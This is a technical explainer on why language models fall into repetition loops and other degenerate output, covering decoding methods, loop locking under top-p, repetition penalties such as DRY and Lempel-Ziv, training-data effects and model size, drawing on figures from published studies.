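# Do more capable language models produce less repetitive or degenerate output, and does safety training cost them capability?

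## What degenerate output is and how models are trained

A language model is a program that continues text. It computes how likely each possible token (a word or part of a word) is to come next, adds one token to the text, and repeats this until the answer ends. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini use language models to produce their answers. A model's output is usually fluent, but sometimes it repeats itself, cycles through minor variations or loses coherence. Researchers call such text degenerate.

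A repetition loop is a stretch in which a model repeats the same words or steps and does not escape unaided. *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?* (Pipis, Garg and colleagues, 2025) documents one in OpenThinker3-1.5B, a small open model that writes out long chains of reasoning before it answers. The model was working on a problem from the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a high-school contest. The problem pairs the letters A to L at random into six two-letter words, alphabetizes the letters within each word and then the list of words, and asks for the probability that the last word contains G. The model found the right formula for the number of pairings, then explained several times, in slightly different words, that each word consists of its two letters in order. It restated the goal of the problem a few times, turned to the pairs that contain G, and came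 back to the same fact. It then repeated "so the word is the two letters in order" again and again and never moved on.

A common view is that repetitive or degenerate output is a symptom of weak models and disappears as models become more capable. A separate claim is that safety training makes models less capable. In 2023 Sébastien Bubeck, then a researcher at Microsoft, said that an early version of GPT-4 got worse at drawing a unicorn once OpenAI trained it for safety, and many people took this as evidence for the second claim. Both claims are empirical, but their terms are vague. "Repetitive or degenerate output" can mean at least four different things, and "more capable" can mean about as many.

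### Four kinds of failure

The most obvious kind of degenerate output is the verbatim loop. *Repetitions are not all alike* (Mahaut and Franzon, 2025) defines this as text in which, from some position onward, every token is the same as the token n places later, where n is the length of the cycle. *Repetition In Repetition Out* (Li, Lan and colleagues, 2023) gives an example from GPT-2, a model OpenAI released in 2019. After a prompt about the collar insignia of generals, GPT-2 wrote that "the Army was not aware of the Army's role in the conflict", then repeated the statement.

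Other text repeats with small variations. It can count upward without end, or repeat one sentence with a new name each time. Long reasoning can also loop in a subtler way. On another AIME problem, OpenThinker3-1.5B made a mistake, reached a contradiction, started over and made the same mistake, then repeated this sequence several more times in different words. A search for identical strings can miss this, and *Circular Reasoning* (2026) notes that methods that work on simple repetition fail to detect loops of meaning. What counts as looping is partly a matter of convention. *Right On Q* (2026) instructs human labellers to count a passage as looping if only a number or one or two words change between repetitions, but not if the model redoes a derivation in different words or goes through a finite list of cases.

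Incoherent text is close to the opposite of a loop, since it need not repeat anything. Some papers still group the two. *Low-Perplexity LLM-Generated Sequences and Where To Find Them* (2025), for example, defines degeneration as nonsense, excessive repetition and looping. Perplexity measures how hard a text is for a model to predict, and the degenerate text in the paper's experiments had surprisingly low perplexity. Looping text should have low perplexity because each repetition is easy to predict. A jumble of unrelated words would have high perplexity, so a filter that catches one failure could miss the other, which is a reason to treat them separately.

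The last failure shows only when answers are compared. A model asked the same open question fifty times may give answers that each read well but have much the same content. The degree to which such answers differ is usually called output diversity. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) tested 25 models on 100 open-ended questions. They used another model to turn each answer into a list of numbers representing its meaning, then compared the lists. In 79% of cases, the average similarity among a model's answers to one question exceeded 0.8, where 1 means identical. Researchers dispute how much sameness that figure implies. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) found that 20% to 32% of pairs of answers with different ideas also exceed 0.8, because both answer the same question. They still found more similarity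 than this baseline explains, though less than the original result suggests.

Evidence about one of these failures does not settle much about the others, because a change that reduces one may worsen another or leave it unchanged. Choosing tokens more randomly reduces loops, but too much randomness makes text incoherent. Sameness can persist at settings where loops are rare. Jiang and colleagues found it when sampling at a temperature of 1.0 (explained below), and Pipis and colleagues found that looping largely disappears at high temperatures in the reasoning models they studied.

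Identical loops can have different causes. Mahaut and Franzon made Pythia, a family of open research models, produce the same repeated text under two conditions. Either the model began repeating spontaneously after an ordinary sentence, or the prompt already contained the repeated sequence twice and the model only had to copy it. The repeating tokens had high probability from the start in the spontaneous loops, whereas their probability started low and climbed in the copied ones. The two conditions also relied on partly different attention heads, the components that carry information from earlier tokens to the current one. A remedy that works on copied loops may therefore fail on spontaneous ones.

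One type of failure can also replace another. In *From Loops to Oops*, Ivgi, Yoran and colleagues (2024) studied fallback behaviour, which is what a model does when it lacks the knowledge to continue correctly. They asked models for more facts than the models could correctly give. Larger models repeated themselves less but made up more facts, so measuring only repetition would have shown an improvement.

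### How a model picks the next token

A language model takes the tokens so far and assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. The probability of a whole text is the probability of its first token, times that of the second given the first, and so on. The model outputs only next-token probabilities, and a separate rule, called the decoding method, uses them to produce text.

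Suppose the model has just stated a fact about two-letter words, and only three tokens can follow. "So" has probability 0.6 and leads to a restatement of the fact. "Next" has probability 0.3 and starts a new step. "Purple" has probability 0.1 and doesn't make sense here. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token, so it picks "So". If each restatement brings the model back to the same three probabilities, greedy decoding will pick "So" every time and the model will restate the fact indefinitely.

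Temperature controls how random the choice of token is. The standard formula, given by Chen and Wang (2026) in *When Do Repetition Loops Lock?*, raises each probability to the power 1/τ, where τ is the temperature, and rescales the results to add up to 1. At a temperature of 0.5 the power is 2, so probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 become 0.36, 0.09 and 0.01, which rescale to 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02. The formula is undefined at zero, but as the temperature falls towards zero, the top token's probability approaches 1 and sampling approaches greedy decoding.

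| | Temperature 0 (greedy) | 0.5 | 1 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "So" (restates) | 1 | 0.78 | 0.60 | 0.47 |
| "Next" (moves on) | 0 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.33 |
| "Purple" (nonsense) | 0 | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.19 |
| Chance of "So" ten times running | 100% | 9% | 0.6% | 0.06% |

The bottom row understates how hard it is to escape a loop, because it assumes that the probabilities stay fixed from one round to the next. In real loops they change, as the Pythia results above suggest. The "Purple" row shows that more randomness also makes improbable tokens more likely. Many systems limit this problem with top-p sampling, which keeps only the most probable tokens, up to a chosen share of the total probability, and discards the rest. With a share of 0.8 at temperature 1, the rule keeps "So" and "Next", drops "Purple", and rescales the remaining probabilities to 0.67 and 0.33.

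### From base model to reasoning model

Developers first train a base model on a very large body of text. They adjust its parameters, the numbers that determine its predictions, so that the actual next token becomes more probable at each position. The base model is trained only to continue text, so when given a question, it may answer it or write more questions in the same style.

All training after this is called post-training. In instruction training, developers show the model requests together with good answers, and it learns to predict the answers. This is still next-token prediction, but on different data. In preference training, people compare two answers to the same request and mark the better one, and developers commonly train a second model to predict these judgements. Reinforcement learning then shifts the language model towards answers that score well. This method, called reinforcement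 learning from human feedback (RLHF), rewards the answer as a whole, whereas earlier stages reward the model for matching an existing text token by token.

Safety training is the part of post-training that teaches a model to refuse harmful requests or handle them appropriately in some other way. It mostly uses the same techniques as the rest of post-training, with examples of dangerous requests and suitable replies. It is one kind of guardrail, which is any measure that limits what a system outputs. A filter that blocks answers after the model has written them is also a guardrail, but it doesn't change the model's parameters, so it can make a product less useful without making the model less capable. Safety training does change the parameters, so it could in principle also make the model less capable.

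Reasoning training teaches a model to write a long chain of intermediate steps before it answers. Developers can use reinforcement learning to reward chains that end in a correct answer, or use distillation, in which a smaller student model learns from the outputs of a larger teacher. OpenThinker3-1.5B was distilled from QwQ-32B, which has about twenty times as many parameters. Microsoft trained Phi-4-reasoning on the outputs of an OpenAI model, then added a light round of reinforcement learning to produce Phi-4-reasoning-plus.

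The stages do not always come in this order, and developers often mix them. For instance, the instruction data may include safety examples, and preference judgements may reward both helpfulness and caution. Comparing a base model with a finished chatbot therefore measures the combined effect of all post-training. Measuring the effect of safety training alone requires two checkpoints (saved copies of a model) that differ only in that training.

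### How researchers measure repetition

The most common measure is rep-n. An n-gram is a run of n consecutive tokens, and rep-n is 1 minus the number of distinct n-grams divided by the total number of n-grams. If each word counts as one token, "the word is sorted so the word is sorted" contains eight 2-grams. Three of them ("the word", "word is" and "is sorted") occur twice, which leaves five distinct 2-grams, so rep-2 is 1 − 5/8 = 0.375.

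Some repetition is normal. Three instruction datasets that Li and colleagues used for training had rep-2 scores between 5.5% and 10.3%. Rep-n misses other failures. A string of random words would score close to zero, better than good prose, which is one reason Li and colleagues also report perplexity on real text. And because rep-n is calculated on one text at a time, it cannot detect when a model gives the same answer fifty times.

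For loops, researchers usually want a yes or no. Pipis and colleagues count a response as looping if some 30-token sequence appears at least 20 times in it, and the loop rate is the share of responses that meet the criterion. They also tried other thresholds. These are some of their loop rates for AIME problems under greedy decoding:

| Model | 10 tokens, 10 times | 10 tokens, 20 times | 30 tokens, 20 times | 30 tokens, 60 times |
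|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenThinker3-1.5B | 84% | 59% | 30% | 27% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 64% | 47% | 37% | 22% |
| QwQ-32B | 49% | 16% | 4% | 3% |

QwQ-32B appears to loop half the time or hardly at all, depending on the column. The stricter figure is more believable here, because when Pipis and colleagues read responses that met only the loosest criterion, nearly all were false alarms, such as a formula that the model had good reason to write out many times. The ranking of models can also change between columns. OpenThinker3-1.5B has a higher rate than R1-Distill-Qwen-32B in three of the columns and a lower one in the fourth.

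The criteria differ even more across papers. *Repetition Neurons* (2024) requires the same 10-token sequence to appear three times at equal intervals within 100 tokens. *LoopGuard* (2026) requires few distinct tokens, high redundancy and a length close to the limit. Mahaut and Franzon count any cycle of more than one token that repeats at least twice. With greedy decoding, they found repetition after 82% of 16,000 ordinary sentence openings, a figure barely comparable with the 4% for QwQ-32B.

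How often a model produces degenerate output also depends on the prompt. Chen and Wang found that under default settings the open model Qwen3-4B looped in 0% of generations when they asked for prose and in 21% when they asked for structured output such as records and lists. For Llama-3.1-8B the figures were 7% and 16%. *What LLMs Think When You Don't Tell Them What to Think About?* (2026) gave models no topic and none of the usual chat formatting, and found degenerate text in 6.8% of generations. The rate was 1.9% for DeepSeek models and 10.3% for Qwen models.

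Decoding may matter most, and outsiders cannot always control it. Google's *Gemini 3 developer guide* recommends keeping the temperature at 1.0 and warns that lower values may cause looping. According to Google Cloud's *Gemini 3.6 Flash* documentation, that model ignores any temperature a user sets. Most laboratory results on loops come from greedy decoding, so outsiders cannot directly repeat them on such a model.

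### What "more capable" can mean

"More capable" can mean that a model has more parameters, learned from more text, went through more post-training, or scores higher on benchmarks, the field's standard tests. Papers differ in which sense they use, often without much comment. Ivgi and colleagues treat parameters, training text and instruction training as three ways to make a model stronger, and they can vary them separately because Pythia comes in eight sizes with 154 checkpoints each. Pipis and colleagues mostly use "higher-capacity" to mean larger.

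The senses of "capable" often go together, but not always. Reasoning training doesn't change a model's parameter count and tends to raise its mathematics scores, yet Pipis and colleagues found that several reasoning models loop heavily while their ordinary instruction-trained counterparts barely loop. The model that loops more is therefore as capable as its counterpart by parameter count and more capable by test score. The distinction also matters for Bubeck's claim about GPT-4, which describes a model that became worse at a task after more post-training.

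## How a repetition loop starts, keeps going and can be interrupted

Greedy decoding, which takes the most probable token at each step, doesn't produce good open-ended writing, even if the model gives good text a high probability. Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019) showed this in *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* using GPT-2 Large, a model with 762 million parameters. They gave the model the openings of web documents, let it write up to 200 tokens, and generated 5,000 passages with each of several decoding methods. They counted a passage as repetitive if it ended in a phrase of two or more tokens that occurred at least three times in a row.

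| Text | Repetitive passages | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Written by people | 0.28% | 12.4 |
| Greedy decoding | 73.66% | 1.5 |
| Beam search (16 candidates) | 28.94% | 1.5 |
| Top-k (k = 40), temperature 0.7 | 8.86% | 3.5 |
| Top-k (k = 40) | 0.78% | 6.9 |
| Nucleus sampling (p = 0.95) | 0.36% | 13.1 |
| Pure sampling | 0.22% | 22.7 |

Beam search tracks several partial continuations at once and returns the one with the highest total probability. Top-k sampling draws from the k most probable tokens, and pure sampling draws from the whole vocabulary using the model's unmodified probabilities.

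The perplexity column suggests why greedy text goes wrong. Greedy text has a perplexity of 1.5, which corresponds to an average probability of about two thirds per token, while human text has a perplexity of 12.4, or about 8% per token. People often write words to which a model assigns low probability, so text in which every word is probable is unlike human writing. Holtzman and colleagues conjectured that this is inherent in language, because people avoid stating the obvious. They inferred that larger models trained on the same next-token objective were unlikely to solve the problem. That prediction covers only next-token training, and developers have since added other kinds of training. *Lempel-Ziv Penalty* (Ginart, Kodali and colleagues, 2025) states that recent frontier chat models mostly don't need a repetition penalty, even under greedy decoding, but it gives no measurements of this.

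Pure sampling almost never looped, but its text was often incoherent. Given an opening about English-speaking unicorns in the Andes, beam search repeated the name of a Mexican university, while pure sampling wrote about "Bolivian Cavalleros" that live in a desert "uninterrupted by town". The incoherence comes from the long tail of the distribution, the tens of thousands of tokens that are each very improbable but together have a noticeable share of the probability. If unsuitable tokens have a combined probability of 1% at each step, a 200-token passage has only a 13% chance of avoiding them all.

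Nucleus sampling, the original name for top-p sampling, cuts off this tail by keeping only the most likely tokens, up to a share p of the total probability. It may keep a single token where the next word is obvious and a thousand where many words would fit, whereas top-k always keeps the same number. With p set at 0.95, nucleus sampling came closest to human perplexity and scored highest on a measure that combines human ratings with diversity. *Closing the Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (Finlayson, Koller and colleagues, 2023) later gave a theoretical reason for its success. It proved that discarding tokens below a probability threshold can guarantee that every token sampled has a nonzero probability in real language.

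### Self-reinforcement

High probability explains why greedy text is bland, but it doesn't fully explain why the text loops. In *Learning to Break the Loop*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2022) describe a model that was continuing an article about a lunar crater. It wrote, "The South Crater is located on the southern edge of the northern highlands", and then repeated that sentence until the text ended.

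Such a loop begins with a sentence made of the model's most probable tokens. Many continuations are possible after that sentence, and the most probable one may begin with the same words, here "The South". These words now match an earlier passage, so the model raises the probability of the word that followed them last time. Greedy decoding picks that word, which makes the match longer and the next word of the old sentence more probable still. When the sentence ends, the model is in nearly the same position as before, except that the text now contains two copies. Greedy decoding keeps repeating the sentence as long as each of its tokens remains the most probable at its position.

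Xu and colleagues measured the effect on a 750-million-parameter model they had trained on Wikipedia articles. They took 1,000 sentences from Wikipedia, 1,000 from books and 1,000 strings of random tokens, repeated each one 100 times, and recorded the probability the model gave each token in each copy. More than 90% of tokens had a higher probability in the second copy than in the first. The average probability kept rising with further copies, then levelled off. This happened even with the random strings, but sentences that were probable to begin with rose faster and levelled off at a high probability within a few copies. Greedy decoding produces sentences of this kind. Sampling helps because it produces less probable sentences and can also leave a repeated sentence partway through.

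The evidence above comes from one mid-sized model trained on Wikipedia, but Chen and Wang found the same pattern in eleven recent instruction-trained models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters. When the researchers repeated sentences up to 200 times, the odds in favour of the typical loop token rose steeply over the first few copies, then slowly in most models. The odds ended at about 400 to 1 in Llama-3.2-3B and about 66 million to 1 in Gemma-2-9B.

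Small differences in a model's chance of continuing a loop can greatly change how long the loop lasts, even when that chance is always close to 100%. Suppose a model is repeating a ten-token sentence and has a 1% chance of escaping at each token. It has about a 90% chance (0.99¹⁰) of completing another copy, and the sentence recurs about 10 times on average. If the chance of escape is 0.01%, the sentence recurs about 1,000 times on average, which takes about 10,000 tokens. In an answer limited to 3,000 tokens, the first loop would almost certainly end before the limit, while the second would have a 74% chance of reaching it.

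This calculation treats the chance of escape as fixed, but self-reinforcement lowers it as the loop goes on. Chen and Wang found that after 200 repetitions, the median chance of leaving the loop during one whole repetition under pure sampling was about 10% in Llama-3.2-3B and 0.016% in Qwen3-8B.

### Copying circuits

Copying from earlier text is usually useful. If an article has mentioned "Marta Kowalski" once, "Kowalski" is a good guess the next time "Marta" appears. Transformer models, the type behind nearly all current chatbots, contain attention heads called induction heads, which find an earlier occurrence of the current token and raise the probability of whatever came after it. Researchers usually attribute the rise in repetition probability to these heads. In a loop, the text at every position exactly matches earlier text, and each copy adds another match. Repetition in the training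 data may also strengthen the tendency to repeat.

Induction heads don't seem to account for every loop, since Mahaut and Franzon found that spontaneous and copied loops relied on partly different heads. To measure each head's contribution in Pythia models with 70 million, 1.4 billion and 6.9 billion parameters, they trained a simple mapping from the head's output to scores for the tokens in the vocabulary. They then compared the score of the token that would continue the loop with that of the most likely token that would break it.

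In the 1.4-billion-parameter model, two heads favoured repetition in both spontaneous and copied loops. In spontaneous loops, they reached full strength only around the second cycle, when the text contained two copies to match. A third head was active mainly in spontaneous loops and a fourth only in copied ones. Most heads favoured repetition a little in spontaneous loops, and none clearly opposed it. In copied loops, several heads favoured other tokens, more strongly with each cycle.

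Mahaut and Franzon suggest that many heads together start a spontaneous loop, and that its first repetitions then activate the copying circuit. The timing fits this account. But the mapping only shows which tokens a head's output favours, so it can't establish that switching the head off would end the loop.

### When a loop locks

Holtzman and colleagues introduced top-p to prevent loops, but Chen and Wang showed that it can also make a loop impossible to escape. Sampling alone should always leave some chance of escape, but most software combines it with top-p. Suppose p is 0.9 and the next token of the loop has a probability of 0.9 or more. That token reaches the threshold by itself, so top-p discards all the others and the loop token's probability becomes exactly 1. Chen and Wang call such a position locked. If every position in a loop stays locked, the loop can never end. A low temperature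 makes locking easier. If the software applies a temperature of 0.7 before top-p, a probability of about 0.82 is enough.

Across the eleven models, it took 5 to 71 repetitions for half of the sentences to lock at every position. With p at 0.9, 71% to 100% of the repeated passages were locked throughout the last ten repetitions measured. None ever locked with pure sampling.

Removing top-p only partly prevents loops, because a model with a very small chance of leaving a loop will rarely leave it. Chen and Wang asked Qwen3-4B for structured output 360 times per setting. Under default settings, 59 answers looped until they reached the 3,000-token limit. With no truncation and the same temperature of 0.6, 53 did. Raising the temperature to 1 cut the number to 24. On Llama-3.1-8B, the same change cut it from 54 under default settings to zero, but the share of answers with at least 90% of the requested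 items fell from 53% to 23%.

The other option is to make the loop token less likely. A model computes a raw score for each token, called a logit, and then converts the logits to probabilities. Penalties lower the loop token's logit before this conversion. Subtracting d from a token's logit divides the token's odds by eᵈ, where e is about 2.72.

If the token that continues a loop has a probability of 0.999, or odds of 999 to 1, top-p sampling at 0.9 will always choose it until its odds fall below 9 to 1.

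| Amount subtracted from the logit | Odds for the loop token | Probability | Locked at p = 0.9? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 999 to 1 | 0.999 | Yes |
| 1 | 368 to 1 | 0.997 | Yes |
| 2 | 135 to 1 | 0.993 | Yes |
| 5 | 6.7 to 1 | 0.871 | No |

A presence penalty subtracts a fixed amount, often around 1, from the score of every token that has already appeared. In this example it changes nothing, because the loop token's probability is still 0.997 after the penalty and top-p raises it back to 1. The table overstates the penalty's effect by assuming that it applies only to the loop token, when in practice it also applies to every alternative that has already appeared in the text. Chen and Wang call a penalty with a fixed maximum "bounded". They proved that a bounded penalty raises the probability at which a position locks but can't prevent locking above that level.

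A frequency penalty subtracts a fixed amount from a token's score for each earlier appearance, so it grows as the loop continues. At 0.5 per appearance, it reaches 5 at the tenth appearance and unlocks the position. But some software counts only appearances in recent text. llama.cpp, a popular program for running models on one's own computer, counts only those in the last 64 tokens by default. If the repeated sentence is ten tokens long and contains the token once, the program can count at most seven appearances. The penalty then stops at 3.5, which leaves the odds at about 30 to 1 and the position locked.

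The measurements are consistent with this reasoning. In ten of the eleven models, a presence penalty of 1 left 77% to 100% of the passages locked, and a frequency penalty of 0.5 with the 64-token limit left 56% to 99% locked. A frequency penalty that counted the whole text left none locked.

The text can still be poor after a model escapes a loop. Long answers need spaces, full stops and common words thousands of times, and a frequency penalty gradually suppresses all of them. When Ginart and colleagues applied a frequency penalty of 0.3 to QwQ-32B with greedy decoding, the model repeated one token until its penalty grew too large, then switched to another and repeated that. In Chen and Wang's tests, even a penalty of 0.1 reduced the share of requested items that Llama-3.1-8B produced from 66% to 43%.

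### The repetition penalty

The setting that most software calls the repetition penalty multiplies or divides instead of subtracting. It comes from CTRL, a language model of 2019. For a token that has already appeared, with logit z and penalty strength θ, the new logit is

- z / θ if z is zero or more,
- z × θ if z is negative.

Typical values of θ are 1.1 to 1.3. The rule needs two branches because dividing a negative logit would move it towards zero and make the token more probable.

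Hollows (2026), in *Gauge dependence and structured-output corruption in sign-branched repetition penalties*, identified a flaw in this rule. The penalty depends on where zero falls on the logit scale, but that position is arbitrary because adding the same number to every logit does not change the probabilities.

Suppose a model is writing JSON, a common format for structured data, and must close a bracket. The closing bracket, which has already appeared in the text, has a logit of 26, and the best alternative, which hasn't, has 21. The bracket is therefore about 148 times as likely. With θ at 1.3, its logit drops to 26 / 1.3 = 20, so greedy decoding picks the wrong token and the output breaks. Subtracting 26 from both original logits gives 0 and −5 and leaves the probabilities unchanged. The penalty then has no effect, because 0 / 1.3 is still 0, and the bracket remains about 148 times as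 likely.

To test this dependence, Hollows ran five models twice with identical probabilities, but with logits shifted up by 5 in one run and down by 5 in the other. At θ = 1.3, between 58% and 96% of the greedily chosen tokens differed between the runs. Much of that difference reflects early divergence, since two texts rarely agree again once they differ. Still, the two runs should have been identical, as they were with penalties that subtract a fixed amount. Logit levels also vary widely between real models, so the same setting penalizes some models much more harshly than others.

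A strong repetition penalty badly damages structured output. When Hollows asked Qwen2.5-Coder-7B for JSON that fitted 200 real-world specifications, 97% of the outputs were valid without a penalty, 95.5% with θ at 1.1, and only 23% with θ at 1.3. But a penalty of 1.1 does little against established loops. With the 64-token window, 31% to 99% of Chen and Wang's passages stayed locked in loops in ten of the eleven models they tested.

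Hollows also tested a repair that converts the logits to log-probabilities before applying the penalty. This fixes the zero point and restored the share of valid JSON outputs to 97% at θ = 1.3. But the repaired penalty is weaker at the same setting, and on six of seven models, no setting Hollows tried suppressed repetition as strongly as the original does at 1.3.

### Penalties on repeated sequences

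The penalties so far treat a bracket that closes a record and a bracket inside a loop alike. DRY, short for "Don't Repeat Yourself", penalizes a token only if it would continue a sequence that has already occurred. It finds the longest stretch at the end of the text that matches an earlier stretch, and looks up which token came next that time. If the match is n tokens long, DRY subtracts

λ × b^(n − a)

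from that token's logit. With the defaults in llama.cpp (λ = 0.8, b = 1.75, a = 2), a three-token match costs 1.4 and a ten-token match about 70, enough to overcome any odds mentioned so far.

In *Don't Repeat Yourself*, Weidmann, Roush and colleagues (2026) tested DRY, which Weidmann had devised in 2024, on three models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters. They measured how often a new token extended a repeat of at least four tokens. DRY lowered this from 12.4% of tokens to 6.5%, compared with 8.3% for the ordinary repetition penalty. A placebo that altered the logits equally often but ignored matches left it at 12.1%, so the reduction comes from the matching. The measure also counts harmless reuse of phrases, so 47% less repetition doesn't necessarily mean 47% fewer loops. The ordinary penalty did better on another measure, the length of text free of loops, with 137 tokens against 107 for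 DRY and 100 for no intervention.

To protect formatting, DRY has a list of sequence breakers, which by default are newlines, colons, quotation marks and asterisks. It never penalizes these tokens, and a match can't extend across one. When Weidmann and colleagues disabled the breakers, mistaken penalties on formatting tokens became more than 23 times as frequent.

Chen and Wang found that the breakers can also keep the penalty from stopping a loop. In a repeated record full of colons and quotation marks, each of these breakers resets the match, so the penalty stays small. If the longest run without a breaker is six tokens, the penalty on any token in the loop is at most 0.8 × 1.75³, or 4.29. That lowers odds of 999 to 1 only to about 14 to 1, so the position stays locked. With a run of seven tokens, the maximum penalty is 7.5, which would unlock it.

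To test this, Chen and Wang inserted colons into ordinary sentences at regular intervals. Of the loops that had locked under top-p, 61% stayed locked under DRY with a colon after every six tokens, compared with 0.2% with a colon after every eight. When they used semicolons, which are not breakers, no loops stayed locked at any interval. In ordinary generation on six models, all 199 loops that survived DRY had runs of seven tokens or fewer.

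The proposed remedy is a further penalty that grows each time the same continuation follows the same 24 tokens, even if there are breakers in between. Adding it to DRY reduced the number of looping answers among 1,800 structured outputs from 167 to 34, and the number that ran to the length limit from 150 to zero.

DRY can also lower accuracy, though the two papers disagree on how much. Chen and Wang found that it lowered the accuracy of Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B by 2.5 to 14.2 percentage points on GSM8K (school-level word problems) and MATH-500 (competition problems). Mathematical derivations constantly reuse expressions, and DRY penalizes even short matches. In one case, Qwen3-4B correctly derived (a + 5)(b + 2) but gave (a + 5)(a + 2) as its final answer. Weidmann and colleagues had found no meaningful loss with Llama-3-70B, which scored 92.1% on GSM8K without DRY and 92.0% with it.

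Different settings explain only part of this. Weidmann and colleagues set DRY to look back 1,024 tokens, and when Chen and Wang used the same range, Qwen3-4B still scored 9.2 points below normal on MATH-500. Perhaps the penalty harms larger models less, but neither paper compares small and large models on the same problems under the same settings.

DRY does the most harm when a user wants repetition. Chen and Wang asked models to copy sentences several times, repeat a chorus after each verse, and include fixed lines in a series of code functions. With DRY, the success rate fell from 95% to 10% on Llama-3.1-8B and from 91% to 12% on Qwen3-4B. In tasks that required the same note in every record of a table or list, every answer scored zero, and later copies of the note contained extra spaces that broke the match. Replacing DRY's penalty with the new count-based one restored normal accuracy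 in mathematics but only about half of the lost ability to copy.

The Lempel-Ziv (LZ) penalty of Ginart and colleagues also detects repeated sequences, but takes its formula from data compression. Programs such as gzip compress text by replacing a repeated passage with a short reference to its earlier occurrence. The LZ penalty calculates how many bits each possible next token would add to the compressed text and adds 0.15 times that number to the token's logit. This makes tokens that continue a repeat less likely relative to new ones. With a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens and a window of 512, a token absent from the window adds about 17 bits. One that occurred in the window without continuing a match adds at most 9, depending on how long ago it occurred, and one that extends a match adds between about 0 and −1.

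Ginart and colleagues tested the LZ penalty on QwQ-32B and R1-Distill-14B with AIME problems and GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. They allowed answers of up to 24,000 tokens and checked for loops with a string search and a GPT-4o judge. The LZ penalty eliminated practically all loops, even under greedy decoding, without lowering scores, and it slowed generation by at most 0.55%. The ordinary repetition penalty left loop rates of up to about 4% at low temperatures.

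This result is somewhat surprising, because the LZ penalty is bounded. At this strength it can lower a token's logit by at most about 2.7, which divides the odds by 15 and would leave the 999-to-1 token still favored by about 67 to 1. The penalty may work because it acts on the first repeated tokens, before self-reinforcement has raised the odds that far. Ginart and colleagues didn't test whether it can end an established loop. They expect it to do worse on requests such as repeating a letter 100 times. They tested only mathematics and science questions, so how much it harms code and tables is unknown.

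### Unlikelihood training

All these methods leave the model unchanged. Unlikelihood training, which Sean Welleck and colleagues proposed in 2019, was an early attempt to remove the tendency to repeat from the model. It lowers the probability of tokens that have already appeared by adding a penalty for each one to the ordinary next-token training loss. The penalty is −log(1 − p), where p is the token's probability, so it is 2.3 when p is 0.9 and only 0.1 when p is 0.1. A second version also applies the penalty to text the model generates.

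Xu and colleagues compared both versions with ordinary training on their Wikipedia model, using greedy decoding. The share of repeated four-word sequences fell from 44.2% with ordinary training to 28.3% with the first version and 7.6% with the second, compared with 1.1% in human text. The second version nearly eliminated repeated sentences, but its text often had little to do with the prompt. On a scale from 0 to 1 for similarity to human writing, ordinary training scored 0.34, the first version 0.57 and the second 0.48. Both versions also made the model slightly worse at predicting real text.

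Unlikelihood training didn't remove self-reinforcement either. When Xu and colleagues fed repeated sentences to the retrained model, the probability of another copy still rose with each repetition. Their own method, DITTO, trains the model on artificially repeated sentences to give each token half the probability it had in the previous copy. After this training, the probabilities fell with each repetition, similarity to human text rose to 0.77, and the model became slightly better at predicting real text. DITTO still left 22% of four-word sequences repeated, more than the second version of unlikelihood training did.

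Most of this advantage depends on greedy decoding. With nucleus sampling, the same model without special training repeated only 1.4% of its four-word sequences, close to the rate in human text.

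## What size, data and instruction training do to repetition

Developers mainly improve models by adding parameters, by adding or selecting training text, and by training them to follow instructions. All of these steps affect repetition, though none is designed to. Two studies from 2023 and 2024 varied these factors separately. The models they tested are several generations old, so their figures describe earlier models better than current ones.

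### Repetition in the training data

People repeat themselves when they write, so models might learn to repeat from their training data. Li and colleagues tested this on five collections of text: Wikipedia articles, web pages, legal documents, biomedical papers and scientific preprints. They sorted the passages in each collection by rep-2, the share of two-word sequences that are repeats, and split them into six parts of equal length, from least to most repetitive. They trained a small GPT-2 model from scratch on each part, then had all the models for a collection continue the same test passages with greedy decoding.

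Within each collection, more repetitive training text led to more repetitive output. Models trained on equally repetitive text from different collections could still repeat themselves to different degrees. The models also amplified the repetition in their training text, with rep-2 scores more than ten times those of the human text.

Training data alone can't explain this exaggeration. Greedy decoding probably accounts for much of it, since Xu and colleagues' Wikipedia model repeated itself heavily with greedy decoding but very little with nucleus sampling.

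Sorting text by repetition also sorts it by other properties. The most repetitive legal passages might be lists of citations, for instance, and lists might encourage loops for some other reason. Li and colleagues therefore ran a second experiment on unsorted text, using a method they call repetition dropout. When a two-word sequence occurred more than once in a training passage, they hid all its occurrences from the attention mechanism 60% of the time. The model then had to predict later words without looking back at the repeated ones. As a control, they hid the same number of randomly chosen words. These are the rep-2 scores of the resulting models:

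| Training text | Ordinary training | Random words hidden | Repeated words hidden | Human text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 47.1% | 38.3% | 9.8% | 3.6% |
| Legal documents | 51.7% | 38.8% | 10.2% | 2.8% |
| Web pages | 74.0% | 63.4% | 25.2% | 4.5% |

Hiding repeated words reduced repetition far more than hiding random ones, which is good evidence that models learn to loop from repetition in their training text. But the method also made the models worse at predicting real text, raising perplexity on Wikipedia from 22.0 to 28.3, compared with 23.5 for the control.

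The loss in prediction suggests that looking back at repeated words is useful. Li and colleagues examined 300 repeated word pairs from Wikipedia and found that about half were grammatical, such as pairs with articles or conjunctions. About a quarter were stock phrases like "pair of", and another quarter concerned the passage's topic, such as the species name "H. gammarus" in an article about lobsters. When they hid the earlier occurrences from a trained model, only the topic words became clearly harder to predict. A model that can reuse a name from earlier in an article may therefore also tend to loop.

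Li and colleagues also argue, on weaker evidence, that older remedies work because they discourage learning from repetition. ScaleGrad, a training method that penalizes all words that have already appeared in the text, lowered rep-2 on Wikipedia from 47.1% to 12.5%. A version that penalized only repeated words, 19% of the total, lowered it to 17.5%. But penalizing an equally large random selection lowered it to 23.0%, so most of the improvement didn't depend on choosing the repeated words.

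### Larger models and instruction training

Li and colleagues studied the effect of size using OPT, a family of base models that Meta released in 2022. Rep-2 fell steeply as the models grew to 6.7 billion parameters, then levelled off. The largest model, with 66 billion parameters, still produced highly repetitive text under greedy decoding.

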